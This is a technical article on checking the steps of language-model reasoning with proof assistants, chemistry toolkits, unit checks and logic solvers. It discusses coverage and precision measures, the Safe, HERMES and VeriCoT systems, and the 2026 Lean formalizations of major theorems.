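# Checking the steps of AI reasoning with proof assistants, chemistry toolkits, unit checks and simulators

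## What it means to check a model's reasoning line by line

Large language models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer it. People read that writing to decide whether to trust the answer, and researchers use it to train and supervise the models. Symbolic checking means testing statements in the writing with software that contains no language model, such as a chemistry toolkit that counts atoms or a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof. Such software follows fixed rules and returns the same result for the same input. Most of the difficulty is in translating English sentences into input the software can read, and in dealing with sentences that no existing software can check.

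A model's *trace* is the text in which it sets out its reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning to verify such text, defines a trace as a finite sequence of steps, each a finite string of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In practice, a *step* is usually a sentence or a line of calculation. A *claim* is a single statement that could be true or false. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, point out that one step may yield several claims and that several steps may support one. If a problem asks for all solutions, there is also a claim that no others exist, which the trace may never state. Some steps contain no claim. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing errors in traces, uses a language model to set aside steps that only plan, hedge or comment.

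### Why a correct answer does not settle the matter

Grading only the final answer takes little effort and is good enough for many purposes. But an answer can pass a test and still be incomplete. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a model gives 2 and −1 as the roots of an equation. Both satisfy the equation, but other roots are missing because the model did not find every solution of x² = 4 in an earlier step. Reasoning that contains a false statement can also end in a complete and correct answer.

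Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, counted how often strong models reach a correct answer despite an error in their reasoning. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions in numbered steps. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection meant to be hard for AI systems. They then labelled each of the 237 solutions by whether its answer was correct and where its first false step was, if it had one. In 130 solutions both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and in 83 the answer was wrong. The other 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning, about one in six of all the correct answers.

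Most of those errors did little harm. Eight were in exploratory branches or in work the model later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that did not change the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the model had to say, in part, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute. It correctly chose "down", but its reason was that an amplitude falls, which does not show that the frequency does.

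The rate can be much higher elsewhere. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, studied Chem-R, an eight-billion-parameter chemistry model, on the task of producing a molecule from a verbal description. About 31% of its exactly correct answers came with a trace that mentioned a chemical group found in neither the description, the model's own answer nor the reference molecule. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step that the text did not support still ended in the correct answer. The same ratio for the physics traces is 24 out of 107, or 22%. These figures count different kinds of error on different tasks, so they should not be averaged, but a grader who checked only the answers would have missed all of these errors.

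A solution can also contain correct intermediate values and still end in a wrong answer. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) builds engineering problems from templates that compute every intermediate value of a reference solution. For the four lowest-scoring models tested, solutions with wrong final answers still contained 46% to 59% of those values.

### Extract, translate, decide

Any symbolic check of a trace has to pick a claim out of the prose, translate it into the language the checker reads, and then test whether it holds. Li and colleagues use a simple version of this process. They use a fixed library of chemical names and synonyms to find claims that the molecule contains a particular group, such as a carboxylic acid. Each name has a search pattern, which RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, looks for in the molecule's graph of atoms and bonds.

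The search is exact. The extraction is also good as far as it has been measured, with a chemist confirming 249 of 257 extracted claims. But nobody counted the claims that the library missed, and a phrase outside its vocabulary is never passed to RDKit.

Translation, or *formalization*, is harder when the claim is an ordinary sentence, and in that case a language model often does the translating (*autoformalization*). *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn each step into a logical formula for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. For example, "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT labels the step "untranslatable". A well-formed formula can also differ in meaning from the sentence, in which case the solver's result is correct for the formula but may not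 hold for the sentence.

The meaning of a pass depends on what the checker tests. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a model solve logic puzzles one assertion at a time, while a program rejects any assertion that contradicts those already accepted. The program accepts a consistent assertion even if the clues do not imply it. Feng and colleagues apply a stronger test, using Z3 to check whether the earlier statements imply the new one. Other systems check only some steps symbolically. *VeryTrace* (2026), for example, recomputes calculation steps with a program but sends assumptions and deductions to a language model.

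### Verdicts and how to count them

A checker can return one of three *verdicts* on a claim: pass, fail or unchecked. A claim is unchecked if the extraction missed it, if it could not be translated, or if there is no tool for it. In practice, unchecked claims are easily mistaken for passes, because a program that prints only errors gives the same empty output for a trace it verified in full and for a trace it could not read.

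*Coverage* is the share of items that get a real decision:

coverage = (passes + fails) / (passes + fails + unchecked)

Coverage, the share of items a checker can decide, can be measured over claims, steps or whole traces, and the three figures can differ widely. If a checker has a 90% chance of deciding any given step, independently of the others, it will decide every step of a ten-step trace only 35% of the time. Feng and colleagues could verify 45.2% of whole traces on a set of small rule-based logic problems, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law. These are pass rates, so coverage would be higher if the solver also proved some traces contradictory. Nobody can compute the coverage of claims for Li and colleagues' chemistry check, because the denominator would have to include the claims the check missed.

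Two further measures concern the quality of the verdicts:

flag precision = fail verdicts that mark real errors / all fail verdicts

error recall = real errors that the checker flags / all real errors

Gull and colleagues check a solution by recomputing each calculation it displays and flagging any result that is not a correct rounding of the recomputed value. If a model writes 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, the check flags it, because the value is 0.95263. Domain experts examined 189 of these flags and confirmed 171, a flag precision of 0.905.

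Recall was much lower than precision. On a separate set of 300 solutions, the arithmetic check and a language model that judged the remaining steps together found 36% of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers, and the arithmetic check alone cannot have found more. A flag from this check is right about nine times in ten, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a step is correct.

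Error recall is also the harder figure to trust, because someone first has to find all the errors. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label most of their traces and two debating language models label all of them. In 79.3% of cases, the two sets of labels agreed on whether a trace contained an error. When both marked a first false step, it was the same step about half the time.

### One trace in full

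Suppose a model is given a school problem about how much 500 g of water warms when heated by burning 2.0 g of ethanol. It writes eight lines of reasoning.

| Line | Claim | Checker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethanol is C2H6O | Chemistry toolkit | Pass |
| 2 | It has one hydroxyl group | Chemistry toolkit | Pass |
| 3 | Its molar mass is 46.07 g/mol | Chemistry toolkit | Pass |
| 4 | That makes 0.0434 mol | Arithmetic and units | Pass |
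| 5 | Combustion releases 1367 kJ/mol | Reference database | Pass (unchecked without the database) |
| 6 | The heat is 59.3 kJ | Arithmetic and units | Pass |
| 7 | All of it enters the water | None | Unchecked |
| 8 | The water warms by 28.4 K | Arithmetic and units | Pass |

Checking the first three lines requires converting the word "ethanol" into a structure, which chemists can type as CCO. A toolkit such as RDKit can then count the atoms, search for the hydroxyl group (an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen) and add up the atomic masses. NIST's *Ethanol*, a page in the US standards institute's chemistry database, lists the same formula and a molecular weight of 46.0684. Checking lines 4 and 6 requires only a division, a multiplication and confirmation that the units cancel.

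Line 5 is different because it reports a measurement that doesn't follow from anything earlier in the trace. A checker has to look it up in a source such as the University of Calgary's *Standard Enthalpy of Combustion*, which gives −1366.8 kJ/mol at 25 °C. The minus sign means that heat is released.

The checkers decide six of the eight steps without the database, a coverage of 75%, and seven with it, or 87.5%. Coverage of whole traces is zero in both cases because line 7 remains undecided.

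Counting claims gives different coverage figures because line 8 depends on a constant that the model never wrote down, the specific heat of water (about 4.18 joules per gram per kelvin). If the extraction treats that constant as a ninth claim, coverage is six out of nine (67%) without the database and eight out of nine (89%) with it. The constant can also cause a false alarm. The table in Thompson Rivers University's *Unit 5 Thermodynamics* lists 4.184, and with that value the displayed 59.3 kJ gives 28.3 K. A checker that requires the last digit to match would fail line 8, although the unrounded heat does give 28.4 K, and this would lower flag precision.

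The unchecked line is also the one most likely to be false. Simple calorimeters exchange heat with their surroundings, as eCampusOntario's *4.3 Calorimetry* explains, and an open burner loses much more. In a worked burner experiment on the revision site Doc Brown, the measured heat of combustion of ethanol comes to 923 kJ/mol against a data-book value of 1367, so about a third of the heat went elsewhere. With the same loss here the water would warm by about 19 K. The trace would have seven passes, no fails and a wrong answer. Its error recall would be zero, and its flag precision would have no value at all, there being no flags. (If the problem says to ignore heat loss, line 7 becomes a premise and the difficulty goes away.)

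Suppose the problem also includes the mass of the glass beaker holding the water, 200 g, and the model uses that in line 8 instead of the water's mass. It divides 59,300 J by 200 g × 4.18 J/(g·K) and gets 70.9 K, which is two and a half times the correct answer. Every check that passed before still passes, because the division is correct, the units cancel to kelvin whether the grams are of glass or water, and lines 1 to 7 have not changed. Coverage is still 87.5%.

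Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, distinguish symbolic validity from *groundedness*. The altered line is symbolically valid because it is well formed, it computes, and its units are consistent. It is not grounded, because that requires applying the right principle to the right quantities in the problem. The researchers deliberately produce such errors, for example by swapping an initial velocity for a final one, to train a model to catch what their unit checker misses. A stricter checker could catch the beaker error if its types recorded the substance along with the unit, but someone would have to foresee the need for that rule and write it.

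### Origins

The idea of trusting a small checker comes from computer-assisted proof. In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language in which a person could write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check it line by line. Robin Milner and his colleagues developed LCF in the 1970s, at Stanford and then in Edinburgh. In the Edinburgh version, only a small core of the program, the kernel, could create an object of the type "theorem", and it did so by applying rules of inference, so bugs elsewhere in the system could not make a false theorem pass. Later proof assistants, including Coq (now Rocq) and Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013, kept a small trusted kernel. This design suits language models well because the kernel applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a careful mathematician or an unreliable model.

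In 2022 researchers found that language models did better when prompted to write out their steps, but the written steps contained arithmetic mistakes. PAL and Program of Thoughts, both from 2022–2023, moved the arithmetic to external software. As Zou and colleagues describe them, PAL has the model translate a problem into a program that a Python interpreter runs, and Program of Thoughts separates the computation from the reasoning in words. Logic-LM and LINC took a similar approach to logic in 2023, with the model translating the whole problem and a solver working out the answer. Usmanova and colleagues object that one mistake in such a translation can make the attempt fail. In their own small test, Logic-LM solved none of 14 grid puzzles, though it was a rival to their system. These methods moved part of the reasoning out of the model rather than checking a trace it had already written,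 and Zi and colleagues note that a Python interpreter will run a wrong formula without raising an error. Also in 2023, researchers at OpenAI released PRM800K, a large set of human labels for individual steps, and used it to train a model that scores steps. Many of today's *learned judges* follow that design.

### Where the views divide

People who build step checkers disagree mainly about whether every step needs a proof. Some want each step proved, in Lean for mathematics or in a solver's language for legal, medical and everyday reasoning. Every step must then either follow from stated premises or become a premise itself, where a reader can see it and reject it. Others think this demands too much of ordinary scientific prose. They would check only what chemistry toolkits, unit and algebra checkers or physics simulators can decide, and report the rest as unchecked.

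Another approach is to have the model write its steps in a typed, structured form from the start, which leaves less room for translation errors. Defenders of learned judges answer that no format or rule will catch every error, so a model trained on the meaning of problems still has to read the steps that pass.

Which of these looks best depends partly on three things researchers are still measuring: how often the formal statement matches the step it translates, whether the written trace reflects what led the model to its answer (called *faithfulness*), and what models start to write once training rewards them for passing the checks.

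## The case for proving every step: Lean and mathematical reasoning

The most demanding way to check a trace is to turn each step into a theorem and prove it. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) take their principle from a textbook on the proof assistant Lean: "the gold standard for supporting a mathematical claim is to provide a proof." They object that a learned judge scores a step without giving evidence that a reader could examine, whereas anyone can rerun a formal proof. Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so a model can make 15 bad attempts and still succeed with a valid sixteenth.

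Liu and colleagues also argue that proving single steps is realistic. A model that cannot prove a whole competition problem may still be able to prove that one line of a solution follows from the line before.

### What Lean's kernel checks

*Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics, explains that in Lean a mathematical statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type. In ordinary programming, a type is a label such as "whole number" that limits what a program can do with a value. In Lean, a proof that A implies B is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the program's type and compares it with the statement. If they match, the statement is a theorem, provided that Lean's axioms do not contradict each other.

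Hardly anyone writes these programs by hand. People and models use *tactics*, commands that build parts of a proof automatically, and the kernel checks the result. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets a file compile even when a proof is missing.

Suppose a trace contains the step "x² = 4x, so dividing by x gives x = 4". A direct translation is:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = 4 * x) : x = 4 := by sorry
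```

Here x is a real number, h is the assumption that x² = 4x, and x = 4 is the conclusion. No prover can replace the `sorry` with a proof, because the statement is false: x = 0 satisfies the assumption but not the conclusion. But if the problem says that x is the side of a square, the step is correct, and the translation has to include that information:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = 4 * x) (hx : x ≠ 0) : x = 4 :=
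  mul_left_cancel₀ hx (by linarith)
```

The library theorem `mul_left_cancel₀` allows the division because it shows that if a is not zero and ab = ac, then b = c. The tactic `linarith` derives x · x = x · 4 from h.

Lean does not check whether the hypothesis hx belongs in the statement. A correct step becomes unprovable if the translator leaves hx out, and Lean accepts a step that loses a root if the translator adds hx without support from the problem.

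### What a reader still has to trust

A reader who relies on a Lean proof trusts the kernel, the axioms, the definitions in the library and the statement itself. The kernel is the easiest of these to double-check, because it is small enough for other programmers to write their own version. One such version, nanoda, is written in Rust, and a false theorem would have to be accepted by both programs.

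Most Lean mathematics rests on three standard axioms: two propositions are equal if each implies the other, one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and equivalent elements become equal when one groups a type into equivalence classes. A single command lists the axioms any theorem depends on.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why that list matters. The security firm had found a text-slicing function that returned an empty string under its logical definition but the entire original string when Lean ran it as compiled code. Lean has an option, `native_decide`, that accepts the output of compiled code as a proof. The researchers combined the two results to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had no flaw. Using the option adds an axiom that the compiler is correct, and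 this axiom did appear in the list. Lean's developers fixed the function within five days.

The library matters because a theorem about prime numbers is only about primes if someone has defined "prime" correctly. Lean's language reference says that a successful check is meaningful if one believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning and that whoever wrote the imported libraries is not "very cunningly malicious". A tool called comparator helps with part of this. According to its documentation on Lean's package site, it guarantees that a proof has the same statement as a reference file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. Somebody still has to write the reference file, which is easy enough for a famous theorem, and many people can read the result. But a single line of a model's solution to a homework problem has no formal statement until something translates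 it.

### A theorem for each step: Safe

Liu and colleagues built Safe to pick the best of several solutions to a math problem. A model writes five solutions, and a language model then splits each into steps. (The fallback is to split at periods and line breaks, which goes wrong when the period is a decimal point.)

Next, GPT-4o reads the problem and the solution so far, and writes a Lean theorem that would support the current step. Its instructions are to skip obvious steps but cover every numerical operation, however simple. One example is the line "So, the original price of the shirt was $36", from a problem in which a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. The theorem assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and that this is 0.4 times the original price, and concludes that the original price is 36. Neither assumption is in the line itself, so GPT-4o had to take them from the rest of the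 problem and work out that 60% off means paying 0.4 of the price.

If Lean accepts the theorem as well formed, the seven-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tries up to 16 times to write a Lean proof of it. Each step ends in one of four states: it needed no check, GPT-4o produced no valid statement, the prover found a proof, or the prover found none. Liu and colleagues ran this process on solutions that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 problems from the MATH collection. The 30,809 valid statements became a benchmark called FormalStep.

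| Outcome | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proof found | 25,017 | 57% |
| Valid statement, no proof found | 5,792 | 13% |
| No check needed, or no valid statement | 12,843 | 29% |

The prover succeeded on 81.2% of the statements it received, but these proofs cover only 57% of all steps. That 57% is Safe's step coverage if only a proof counts as a verdict, and it includes proofs of some statements that do not match the step they came from.

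Because the states are noisy, Safe does not reject a solution over one missing proof. It feeds the sequence of states to a small neural network (an LSTM), which reads them one at a time and keeps a running summary as a vector h. After the last step, the network computes

score = σ(W · h + b)

where W and b are learned numbers and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the score between 0 and 1. The network never sees any mathematics. All it receives is a sequence like "proved, proved, skipped, not proved", and about 2,000 solutions with known outcomes were enough to teach it which patterns tend to go with correct answers. Safe then multiplies this score by a learned judge's score, with a weighting, so that a very low value from either one counts heavily against the solution.

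The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two of the four models Liu and colleagues tested. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH-500 high-school competition problems, and CollegeMath university problems.

| Model and test | One solution | Best single learned judge | Lean states alone | Safe | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 95.5 |
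| Llama 3.1, MATH-500 | 49.1 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1, CollegeMath | 52.6 | 58.3 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 95.0 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 76.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o, CollegeMath | 73.4 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 81.5 |

Across all four models, Safe improved on a single solution by 0.8 to 12.1 points. Most of this comes from having five solutions to choose from, and a learned judge chooses nearly as well. Safe never beat the best single judge by more than three points, and it was half a point behind on CollegeMath with GPT-4o. Some of Safe's advantage may come from using a second judge, whether or not that judge relies on proofs. On MATH-500 with Llama 3.1, the best pair of learned judges reached 59.6%, against 60.0% for Safe. The gap was larger with DeepSeek-Math, where the best pair reached 50.1% and Safe reached 52.4%.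 This is the best evidence in the paper that the proofs add something a second learned judge would not.

Safe also requires a lot of computation. The prover averaged about seven attempts per step with a limit of 16, and 2.7 with a limit of eight. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes four to eight times as many model calls as scoring it with a learned judge.

Safe proves each theorem separately, so even proving every step of a solution would not prove its answer. It does not check that the assumptions of one theorem are the conclusions of earlier ones, or that the steps together reach the answer. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) describes a similar problem inside Lean proofs, where a step can be true on its own but unusable for the current goal.

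### Why a failed proof does not show an error

A proof shows that a formal statement is true, but failing to find one doesn't show that the statement is false. Liu and colleagues note that a correct step may fail because the translator wrote an unprovable statement or because the prover ran out of attempts. In their data, 56.7% of the proved steps belonged to solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed. This measure is indirect, since a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps, but it suggests that a failed proof is weak evidence that a step is wrong.

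Correct solutions can also fail these checks, as Hu, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) found in *StepProof*. They had Llama 3 8B formalize the GSM8K reference solutions, which were already known to be correct, sentence by sentence for Isabelle, another proof assistant. On the first attempt, 6.1% of the solutions passed in full. With ten attempts per step, 27.9% passed in full, and in 50.5% no step passed. Even with ten attempts, a checker that treated every failure as an error would have rejected almost three quarters of these correct solutions.

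The model was small and had only Isabelle's basic library, so a current system should do much better. But Hu and colleagues found that extra attempts soon stopped helping, and they attributed the main limit to the sentences themselves, many of which cannot be turned into provable statements. One of their examples, "Make sure you see why this is the case", contains no claim to prove. Another, "This is the set of solutions to our original congruence", claims that several earlier lines of algebra neither lost nor added a solution, but it does so by referring back to those lines. The same proof also justified one step in the sentence *after* it, where a checker working in order cannot use the justification.

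The researchers then edited 100 number theory proofs by hand to suit the checker, and the share that passed in full rose from 6% to 12%. In their worked example, the edits included deleting the sentence about the set of solutions. This made the proof easier to check, but it also removed a claim that a careful reader would want checked.

Newer models have reduced these failures but not eliminated them. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gave about 17,800 theorem statements to Claude models, mostly Sonnet 5. The model had to write each step of its proof in both English and Lean, without seeing Lean's response, so a second model didn't have to infer afterwards which Lean statement matched each English step. When Lean rejected a proof, another model call classified the failure and could repair a pure syntax error once. About half of the 13,007 proofs that survived the initial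 filtering passed in full.

To find out what the failures meant, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 look for the first wrong step in a sample of these proofs without seeing the labels. It gave a usable answer for 99 proofs, and found an error in one of the 52 that had passed and 27 of the 47 that had failed. If Opus 5 is right, almost every pass was deserved, but the flag precision for whole proofs (the share of failed proofs that contained an error) was only 57%.

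The false alarms were concentrated in particular kinds of failure. When a proof stopped because an automatic tactic could not finish its goal, for example, Opus 5 judged 23 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discarded all attempts whose first failure was of this formal kind. They used the remaining 10,634 proofs, with 152,005 labelled steps, to train a small learned judge. The labels are still imperfect. In each of the two largest classes of supposedly mathematical error, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound.

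### Checking while the model is still reasoning

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean during the reasoning instead of afterwards. The system prompts the reasoning model to pause at each critical step and submit it for checking. A translator model writes the step as a Lean statement, which has to compile. The system then translates the statement back into English, and the reasoning model judges whether it means the same as the original step. If it does, a prover tries to prove both the statement and its negation, with four attempts in the main experiments.

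Trying to prove the negation makes a real fail verdict possible. In the division example above, a prover could use x = 0 to refute the version without hx, and the model would be told that the step is wrong as translated. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the step is unchecked and the model has to proceed with caution. HERMES also stores the steps it has proved and adds the three most relevant ones as assumptions in the next statement, which links the steps in a way that Safe does not.

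With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reasoning model, a single HERMES solution was correct on 70% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest, compared with 50% for the model alone. Accuracy rose from 95.8% to 98.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.6% to 33.6% on HARDMath2, the hardest of the four test sets. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there is six problems. All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens per problem, which is tight for a reasoning model. Ospanov and colleagues measured correct answers but not whether the traces contained fewer false steps.

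They also reran Safe with a newer translator and prover. With DeepSeek-V3.2, its accuracy rose by at most 3.3 points on any of the four tests, reaching 60% on the AIME. A stronger prover therefore helps, but giving the model the verdict while it can still revise its reasoning seems to matter more.

HERMES also used between a sixth and a quarter as many reasoning tokens as choosing among five solutions, because it writes only one. Ospanov and colleagues estimate that its total computation, including the translator and prover, is comparable to that of one unaided solution. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, choosing among 20 or more solutions was more accurate than HERMES but took about 28 times as many tokens.

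Ospanov and colleagues report coverage of 87% on MATH-500 and 76% on the AIME, where coverage is the share of formalized steps for which the prover found a proof. The model called the checker 5.5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 times on the AIME, and the steps it did not submit went unchecked. Coverage of all the steps in a trace must therefore be lower, but they give no figure for it. Geometry was the most common topic among the steps that the prover could neither prove nor refute, at 30% of those sampled. Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, has about 5,800 declarations in geometry and more than 56,000 in algebra, so a prover has much less to build on in geometry.

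### What the large formalizations of 2026 change

Gaps in Mathlib and weak provers are now much smaller obstacles than they were when Liu and colleagues built Safe. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* announces the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents built many of the concepts that Mathlib lacked.

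In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presented a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the Lean version, which is 43.1 million lines long. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 2.05 million declarations and state that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

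Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that 15 people spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. An AI workflow called FormaTheoria proved that theorem and three later ones in about seven months of 2026. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) said in September that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves because AI can generate it.

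Formal proof can still take a lot of computation. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of the 30,300 theorems that the agents proved, including some that the final proof does not use. At that rate, checking a ten-step trace would take two million tokens, but the actual number should be much lower because most steps in ordinary traces are far easier than research-level lemmas. Anthropic's researchers also formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a major result in number theory, in three days using only three personal subscriptions. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London, expects such techniques to make it possible to rigorously check mathematics written by language models.

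Making proofs easier to produce does not solve the problem of checking the statements. A reader who wants to trust the Fermat proof only has to check the final statement, which fits on one line. If an intermediate theorem differs from what its author intended, either a later proof fails or the difference does not matter. (The classification of finite simple groups takes more checking, because its statement depends on the definitions of all the groups on the list.) Safe produced a similar number of theorems, 30,809, from solutions to just 500 school problems. Each of those theorems has to match its own English sentence, and a better prover cannot check whether it does.

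### Finished proofs and raw traces

A finished formal proof also leaves out most of the reasoning that produced it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from what the agents wrote while they worked. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned route after another pointed out that it relied on a false claim. On the eighth day, an agent gave the class number of an algebra as 1, noticed that this did not fit a formula, and settled on 2. On the ninth day, an agent described finding "a beautiful route" to a lemma, then gave it up because the tools it needed were missing. The excerpts also include time estimates, such as one of weeks for a step that took two hours and 16 minutes.

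A step checker would have trouble with this material. It would have to leave the plans and time estimates unchecked. It might well flag the class number error, but the agent fixed that a few sentences later. To be useful, the checker would have to identify which claims the agent still relied on at the end, and Lean does not provide that information.

None of the false starts casts doubt on the theorem. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems in the final proof from source, then built them as a single project. That build fails if any `sorry` remains or if the result uses axioms beyond the three standard ones. Comparator confirmed the statement, and nanoda accepted every declaration.

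In human mathematics too, a formal proof of a theorem does not necessarily verify the written argument for it. Axiom's team found 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the published record. The most substantial was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton and colleagues found an issue in a published argument and used a different one. The formal proof establishes the classification without showing that the published argument was right.

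Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the trace and keep the formal proof. But someone who reads traces to supervise a model also needs to understand the discarded attempts. Anthropic says it has not independently verified the mathematical claims in the excerpts it published.

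## Proving steps outside mathematics: logic solvers on legal, medical and everyday reasoning

Steps in a mathematical reasoning trace depend on definitions already written in Lean, but tax law and medicine have no equivalent of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. A step such as "Charlie is at most 18" may depend on a birth date in the question and an unstated fact about ages. People who want every step proved see this as a good reason to try, because a proof has to state such assumptions.

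### What a solver decides

Most of these checkers use Z3, the solver behind VeriCoT. Z3 is a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, which means it has built-in rules for numbers, strings and a few other kinds of object, so nobody has to supply the fact that 17 is less than 18. If Z3 finds values that make all the formulas in a set true, it returns "sat" and can print those values. If it shows that no such values exist, it returns "unsat". It can also return "unknown" when it runs out of time or its method is incomplete, as *Sequent-Prover* (2026) explains, and it can return an error when it cannot read the input.

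To test whether a step follows, a checker adds the step's negation to what the trace has already established. If the result is unsat, the step cannot be false while the rest is true, so the rest *entails* it. A second query adds the step itself. With K for the established statements and F for the new one, the two queries can come out in four ways:

| K and not-F | K and F | Relation |
|---|---|---|
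| unsat | sat | K entails F |
| sat | unsat | K contradicts F |
| sat | sat | F is consistent with K but does not follow from it |
| unsat | unsat | K contradicts itself |

In the last case, every statement follows from K, whether true or false, so a checker that ran only the first query would pass all the later steps. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a system for judging syllogisms, therefore first tests whether the premises conflict and, if they do, leaves the decision to language models.

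The third case is common in ordinary prose because people leave out what their readers already know. In this case Z3 can often produce a counterexample, a situation in which everything in K holds and the step is false, whereas the Lean provers in Safe could only fail to find a proof. A counterexample proves that the step does not follow from K, but the step may still be correct because K may lack a premise.

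### Charlie's benefits claim

VeriCoT, which Feng and colleagues built mostly at Amazon Web Services (AWS), is designed to find the missing premise. It translates a step into logic and runs the two queries. If the step neither follows nor conflicts, it prompts a language model for supporting premises. In the worked example, children qualify for benefits under the rules in a document if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The model being checked concludes that Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies in 2023.

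| Step in the trace | Premise the model adds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The document |
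| Charlie qualifies | None | |

The second step takes the most work. The symbols left over from the first step cover people, birth years and who lives with whom, but not ages, so the first attempt at translation fails. The model then declares a new function for a person's age in a given year and tries again, with up to three such rounds. Once the step is a formula, Z3 finds that nothing established so far limits Charlie's age. The model proposes the premise

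∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

which means that for any person x and year y, the age is at most the difference. VeriCoT keeps a proposed premise only if it is consistent with K. With Charlie and 2023 filled in, this one gives age ≤ 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the step follows.

The third step misquotes the document's age limit as 18 instead of 21. It still passes, and should, because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. The last step needs no new premise.

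A step that does not pass gets one of three labels. If the last step had been "Charlie does not qualify", the label would be *contradiction*. If the document had no rule about benefits, the third step would be *ungrounded*, since no premise from the text would support it. A step is *untranslatable* if the model found no adequate formula for it. In the terms used so far, a contradiction is a fail and an untranslatable step is unchecked. An ungrounded step falls between them, because a better search might still find the premise.

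The labels for contradictory and ungrounded steps are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that if the trace had said Charlie was "at most 15", VeriCoT would report a contradiction with the premise about ages. But that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and a 14-year-old satisfies both statements. Z3 would find the step consistent but unsupported, so the label would be "ungrounded". To get a contradiction, the model would also have to supply the lower limit that people apply without noticing, that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

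### What the pass rates rest on

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT on reasoning traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that also translated the traces into logic. The three test sets were ProofWriter (small sets of artificial facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (US tax law). All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Traces that pass | Correct answers, passing traces | Correct answers, all traces | Traces that pass without generated premises |
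|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 3.3 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 2.9 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 0.6 |

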